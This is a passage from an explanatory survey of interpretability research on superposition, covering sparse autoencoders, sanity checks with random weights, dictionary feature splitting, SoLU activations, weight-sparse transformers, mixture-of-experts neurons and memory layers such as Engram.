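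These neurons meet the condition of use better than the phrase neurons do, but we can't be sure that they respond to only one feature. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text. It might also respond to something rare, such as a few little-known people, that tests on a sample of ordinary documents would probably miss.

Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied between features. Some facts about people and some contexts had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Other features were spread across more neurons in larger models, possibly because the model had split them into more specific features. For example, a small model might have a single neuron for words in capital letters, whereas a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations,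 constants in code and capitals used for emphasis online.

### 4,096 directions from 512 neurons

Because neurons are a poor guide to the features that share them, Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for other directions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 units, on 8 billion sets of its neuron activations, and focused on one with 4,096 units.

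A few of the 4,096 units were examined very closely, including one for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens that activated the unit. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the tokens when the unit was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active. The unit missed some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic unit responded to those.

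No single neuron was equivalent to the unit for Arabic script. The unit's direction had substantial weights on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity best matched the unit's responded to a mixture of languages other than English. A researcher who examined only neurons could easily conclude that the model had no feature for Arabic script.

The autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, so a unit's effect on the model's output is an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic direction from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights. An autoencoder for that model also had an Arabic unit, and the correlation between the two units' activity was 0.91.

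Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these examples because they were easy to check, since a simple program can recognise Arabic characters but not text about fantasy games. They argue from broader tests that the typical unit is also interpretable. The layer is in superposition if at least 513 of the 4,096 units, or about one in eight, stand for separate features that the model uses. This is the most convincing case of a layer with more features than neurons, but the model was tiny and they checked only a handful of units in this much detail.

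### Autoencoders on models with random weights

Finding thousands of convincing features would not be evidence about what a model had learned if autoencoders produced such features from any set of activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by training autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights.

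The researchers measured interpretability with an automated test. A language model reads text examples that activate a unit and describes what they have in common, then uses that description to predict which tokens in new examples activate the unit. In many cases, especially for the larger models, units from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's input vector with fresh random noise, so the same token no longer had the same vector each time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

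This result is less surprising given that an untrained Pythia model assigns a random direction to each of about 50,000 tokens, in a residual stream with at most 4,096 dimensions. Only one token is present at each position, so it is easy to identify from the activations. A matrix multiplication turns a sum of a few directions into a sum of a few other directions, so later layers can preserve much of this structure. The random network therefore represents more features than it has dimensions, and researchers can recover them, but the network doesn't use them for anything, since its predictions are worthless.

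Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In the random networks, units mostly responded to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as we would expect if the model had learned more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are inadequate, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing the model has learned.

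They also note that Bricken and colleagues did find a clear difference in interpretability when they compared their model with a random one-layer transformer. The Arabic unit has further support because removing it made predictions worse in the expected way. A high interpretability score for a unit in a large model is much weaker evidence without such an experiment.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

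Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let each direction move but kept its overlap with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. They compared both versions with ordinary autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

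The version with limited movement did almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88 instead of 0.90 on the automated interpretability test. It also did well in an editing test, in which researchers try to make the model answer as if Paris were in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and did noticeably worse at editing.

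A unit can learn a lot about a feature even if it must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Suppose the starting direction is at right angles to a real feature. The unit can move to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. This new direction still has length one and an overlap of exactly 0.8 with the start, but its overlap with the feature has risen from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Training can also change when the unit switches on.

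The results for autoencoders with completely fixed directions are harder to dismiss, because these sometimes matched ordinary autoencoders in a test of whether a single unit could identify a concept such as a text's topic or language. Among tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any common concept by luck, so finding one is poor evidence that the language model has a feature for that concept. The same caution applies to units that seem to represent people.

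Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

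The features in these artificial data were packed extremely tightly. If each present feature has a value of about 1, the interference in a simple readout has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would wrongly detect about 400 absent features on every input. A real network could hardly use features packed this tightly, so autoencoders may do better on real activations. But the autoencoders' bias toward common features matches the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, where autoencoders had units for common concepts much more often than for rare ones.

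Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. That seems fair, because the close study of the Arabic unit holds up under both sets of controls, while the controls undermine claims that a model has millions of features when those claims are based on how well an autoencoder scores.

### Why larger dictionaries don't count features

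After *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers trained much larger autoencoders, often called dictionaries because they list directions. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had about twice as many. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries had 73,728 units for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, which is 32 for each dimension of the residual stream in both models. Researchers choose these sizes before training, so a dictionary's size doesn't measure how many features the model has.

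A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several. Suppose a model represents the sixteen coloured shapes with eight features, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. A dictionary with eight units needs two of them to represent a red triangle. A dictionary with sixteen units can learn a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape, and then it needs only one unit for the red triangle.

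Training favours the second arrangement because training penalises using many units at once. A common penalty adds up the strengths of the active units. If "red" and "triangle" each have a strength of 1, their total is 2. A single unit that points along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary would therefore give a count of sixteen features for a model that has eight.

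Patrick Leask and colleagues found combinations of this kind in real dictionaries in 2025. They trained a small second autoencoder on the directions that a larger one had learned, and many of those directions turned out to be sums of simpler ones. A unit for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This weakens the argument from little-known people, because it suggests that a unit for a person can appear even if the model represents that person by shared attributes.

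Splitting weakens the large counts as evidence more than the small ones. The 4,096 units from the one-layer model would have to merge in groups of eight, on average, to fit into 512 dimensions without overlap. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but if we use the 16,384 dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in, the 12 million working units in Claude's largest dictionary would have to merge in groups of more than 700. Groups that large are possible, because 24 yes/no attributes are enough to produce 16 million combinations. We can't tell from the number of units alone how many of them stand for combinations.

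Interventions also leave open whether a unit represents a single feature or a combination of simpler ones. If a researcher strengthens a unit for Einstein, the model may write about Einstein because it has a feature for him or because the researcher has strengthened "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" together. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show that the unit affects answers in a way that no sum of the simpler directions can reproduce.

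### Days of the week on a circle

Splitting can also happen when a feature has more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues searched dictionaries for groups of related units and found that the days of the week lie on a circle in the model's activations, and the months of the year on another. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the position on the circle, the answer changed to match, so the models apparently use the circle for these calculations.

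A dictionary might describe this circle with seven units, one for each day. Engels and colleagues' definition counts it as a single two-dimensional feature. Merging the seven units reduces the number of features by six, but the merged feature needs two dimensions instead of the usual one. To decide whether a layer is in superposition, we should therefore compare the total number of dimensions its features need with the number the layer has.

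If the 4,096 units in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary all belonged to groups like the days of the week, with seven units sharing two dimensions, they would need about 1,170 dimensions, more than twice the layer's 512. If each group instead had a hundred units, like the years of a century, they would need only about 82. But most units probably don't belong to such groups. Arabic script and DNA sequences, for instance, are hardly points on a common curve. The case for superposition in that small layer therefore remains strong, though nobody yet knows whether a large model has thousands, millions or billions of features.

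## What happens when a model gets more neurons, or sparser ones?

Nobody can yet count the features in a large model, but researchers can change its neurons and see how that affects the way features share them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a trained network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, features share neurons because there are fewer neurons than features. Adding neurons should then reduce the sharing, and preventing the sharing without adding neurons should make the model worse.

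Comparing existing models of different sizes gives only weak evidence about the effects of more or sparser neurons. Larger Pythia models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied between features. Experiments that deliberately make these changes are more informative.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

Anthropic tried to discourage sharing in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's feed-forward blocks with one they called SoLU:

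SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*).

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to one, with nearly all of the total going to the largest inputs. Multiplying each input by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This shrinks features spread over many neurons, while features that use a single neuron keep nearly all their strength.

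With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more, as we would expect if sharing had been useful. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, made the new models perform about as well as ordinary ones. The differences were equivalent to at most 5% of model size, in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

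Three of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which type of model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the model with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

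The other features seem to have remained in weak activations. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm enlarges it again if no stronger feature is present. One researcher sorted about a thousand texts that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". Weak activations came from unrelated texts much more often after the LayerNorm than before. The sorting was not blind, so his judgments could be biased.

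Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of what else it responds to. The loss in performance without the LayerNorm is better evidence for scarcity than the count of interpretable neurons, but the LayerNorm may also have helped for other reasons, since the researchers originally added it to improve training.

### Twice as many neurons as features

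Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, could change the number of neurons directly. Their network had one layer of ReLU neurons and had to recover 512 sparse features from 64 random mixtures of them. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so about eight were present at a time.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but differed widely in how much their features shared neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five more had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

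A shortage of neurons can't explain that sharing, since these networks had two neurons for every feature. Training had reached one of several equally good arrangements. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress interference from other features, so the researchers started every neuron with a bias of about −1. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss.

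Starting with a negative bias, which separates the features, raised the loss slightly in models with 256, 384 or 512 neurons. It lowered the loss slightly in models with more than 512, which had more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues concluded, without much confidence, that sharing neurons between features is how a network compensates for having too few neurons.

Even in the most monosemantic networks, some neurons each responded to many features. There were slightly more of these neurons than inputs, with about 65 for 64 inputs, 33 for 32, and 130 for 128. Together they computed an approximate linear copy of the features, which the network used to adjust its confidence in its output. Adding neurons would not necessarily remove this kind of sharing, because it has a function besides saving room.

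### Extra neurons and the long tail

All these networks had 512 features to learn. Text has many rare features, so a larger network trained on text can also use its extra neurons to store features that a smaller one would leave out.

Suppose a feature's value to a network is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank. Suppose also that the network gives a feature its own neuron if its value is above some limit, drops it if its value is less than a hundredth of that limit (a factor invented for this example), and otherwise makes it share neurons with other features. In Scherlis and colleagues' account, both limits depend on how much a little more capacity would lower the loss, so they should fall together as the network gains neurons.

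Doubling the number of neurons halves both limits. If the top 1,000 features had their own neurons and the next 99,000 shared neurons before the doubling, then 2,000 have their own and 198,000 share afterward. The average neuron carries as many features as before.

The result is different if the features' values fall steeply. In one of the 2022 toy experiments, each feature was worth 0.7 times as much as the one before, so value fell by a factor of 100 over only about 13 features (0.7¹³ is about 0.01).

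| How value falls with rank | Neurons | Features with their own neuron | Features that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/*r* | original number | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| As 1/*r* | doubled | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| By a factor of 0.7 each time | original number | 1,000 | about 13 |
| By a factor of 0.7 each time | doubled | about 2,000 | about 13 |

If text contains a long tail of features, a larger model should give more features their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons should grow just as fast. Once the model has learned every feature worth learning from the text, extra neurons should reduce the sharing.

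This makes experiments on common features hard to interpret. Researchers who track only common features will see them move to their own neurons as a model grows, and could easily conclude that sharing is disappearing, even if thousands of newly learned rare features share other neurons.

### One connection in a thousand

More neurons usually mean more weights and more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by connecting each neuron to only a random subset of the inputs, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation.

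In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let training determine which connections to keep. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of remaining weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They could then add neurons without adding nonzero weights. Spreading a feature over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so this design discourages features from sharing neurons.

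They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

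The circuit for quotation marks was small enough to understand completely. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. These two neurons and the parts of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of the circuit's parts were monosemantic on all the training data.

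Making a fixed-size model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. That supports the scarcity explanation, although widening also increases the number of positions where training can place connections.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other roles. They suggest that a little sharing of neurons between concepts may always be worthwhile, or that avoiding it may require widths closer to the millions of units in large sparse autoencoders than the thousands in their models.

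A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models such as the smallest Pythia.

Neither result is strong evidence about rare features. Quotation marks, brackets and loops are among the most common features of Python code, so they are the most likely to get their own neurons. Gao and colleagues also gave their models a separate table of how often one token follows another, so that the sparse weights would not have to store these frequencies. We don't know how the models would store a million rare facts.

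### Sharing in mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts add neurons with much less extra computation, because each token uses only a few of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared small mixtures of experts with ordinary networks on artificial data. The mixtures were consistently more monosemantic at a similar loss. They also lacked the sudden switches between arrangements that Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy networks.

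Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They used sparse probes, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, to test 12 models for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, they picked the layer whose neurons identified it best, or the best layer and expert in mixture-of-experts models.

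In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough, while ordinary models usually needed several. Total parameter count can't explain the difference, because OLMoE, a mixture that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model of about the same total size. Mixtures did better when they used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. The neurons in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, were less clean than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

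The method favours mixtures in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens sent to it by the router, which had already done some of the sorting. A mixture also has many more experts than an ordinary model has layers, and so more chances to produce a good result. The advantage may still be real, since a neuron in an expert never processes the tokens that the router sends elsewhere, but it comes from the router and the neuron together.

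The probes could also easily miss rare features. Herbst and colleagues started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them without the concept. Suppose a "LaTeX" neuron also responds to 100 little-known people, each mentioned once in a million tokens. Among the 2,500 tokens without LaTeX, we would expect only 100 × 2,500/1,000,000 = 0.25 mentions of these people in total. The neuron would look monosemantic in the test even though it responded to 101 things.

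A design that only rotated features to align with individual neurons would raise probe scores without changing how many features the layer holds, so a high score also isn't a measure of the number of features.

Whole experts seem to be shared too, though studies disagree about how much. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each of hundreds of experts, based on the 20 texts on which that expert had its largest effect. The descriptions were often narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or the administrative geography of Iran. Using most of these descriptions, a second model could distinguish new texts on which the expert was active from texts on which other experts were active.

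*RouterInterp* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the features most closely linked to one expert are often unrelated. For example, an expert that is often active on Spanish text will have many other roles, and Spanish will be only a small part of what it does.

Simple arithmetic supports *RouterInterp*. If a model uses 6% of its experts on each token, the average expert processes about one token in 16. Iranian provinces and counties come up much less often, so an expert for them must also do many other things, unless the router hardly ever uses it. The expert may have its largest effect on texts about Iran and smaller effects on everything else. Looking only at the texts with the largest effects would hide this, much as looking at the strongest activations hid other features in the SoLU models.

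The common concepts in these tests seem easier to find in single neurons when a model has many experts. But mixture-of-experts models with more total parameters also answer more factual questions correctly. So at least some of the added neurons probably store things that a smaller model would have left out, as we would expect if there is a long tail of rare features.

The best test would be to search a large mixture-of-experts model for neurons tied to little-known people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, has more neurons than Wikidata has people. Nobody seems to have published such a search.

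### Memory layers and Engram

A memory layer takes the idea of rarely used units further. It has a large table of slots, each with a key vector and a value vector. For each token, the layer compares a vector computed from the residual stream with the keys, picks the few slots that match best, and adds up their values, weighted by how well they match. A slot is much like a neuron, with the key as its input weights and the value as its output vector, but it contributes only when it is among the best matches.

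Comparing a vector with a million keys would be slow, so designers often build the keys from two lists of 1,000 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, identifies a slot, so searching a million slots takes 2,000 comparisons.

In 2024 Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta trained models with up to 128 billion parameters in such tables. These models did better than ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, and they improved most on factual questions. We would expect this if ordinary models lacked room for facts, but the result doesn't show whether each fact has its own slots.

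In a 2025 experiment, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by changing only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary training text did. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they changed all the weights to teach the same facts. The slots used by the new facts must have overlapped fairly little with those needed for the old questions. But a layer reads several slots at once, so a fact may be spread over slots that also serve other rare facts.

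DeepSeek's Engram, introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026), uses a fixed formula called a hash to turn the last two or three tokens into slot numbers, so it doesn't have to compare any keys. The model fetches the vectors in those slots, adjusts their strength to fit the context and adds them to the residual stream. It can thus look up names and fixed phrases such as "social security" directly, whereas the early layers of an ordinary model have to recognise them with their neurons.

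Engram cannot give every phrase its own slot. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and the largest version, Engram-40B, has 18.5 billion parameters in its memory. Even if every parameter were a separate slot, more than 100,000 sequences would have to share each one. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, but some that do will still share a slot. Engram therefore uses several hashes for each phrase. Two phrases that share a slot under one hash rarely share one under the others, so the combination of slots identifies the phrase, as three shared neurons did in Pythia.

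For its main comparison, DeepSeek trained a mixture of experts with 27 billion parameters and Engram-27B, which has the same total but replaces some of the experts with the memory, on 262 billion tokens each. Engram-27B scored 3.4 points higher on the exam questions of MMLU and 5 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks. In other tests, models did best when about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that would otherwise go to rarely used experts went to memory instead, and moving too many made the model worse.

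The memory seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Switching it off in the trained model cut scores on factual tests to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. This probably exaggerates how much the model depends on the memory, since the model was never trained to work without it.

The better reasoning scores suggest that the lookups freed ordinary neurons for other work. If so, those neurons might respond to fewer things than before, or they might have come to represent other rare features. Comparing individual neurons in the two 27-billion-parameter models could show which happened, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.
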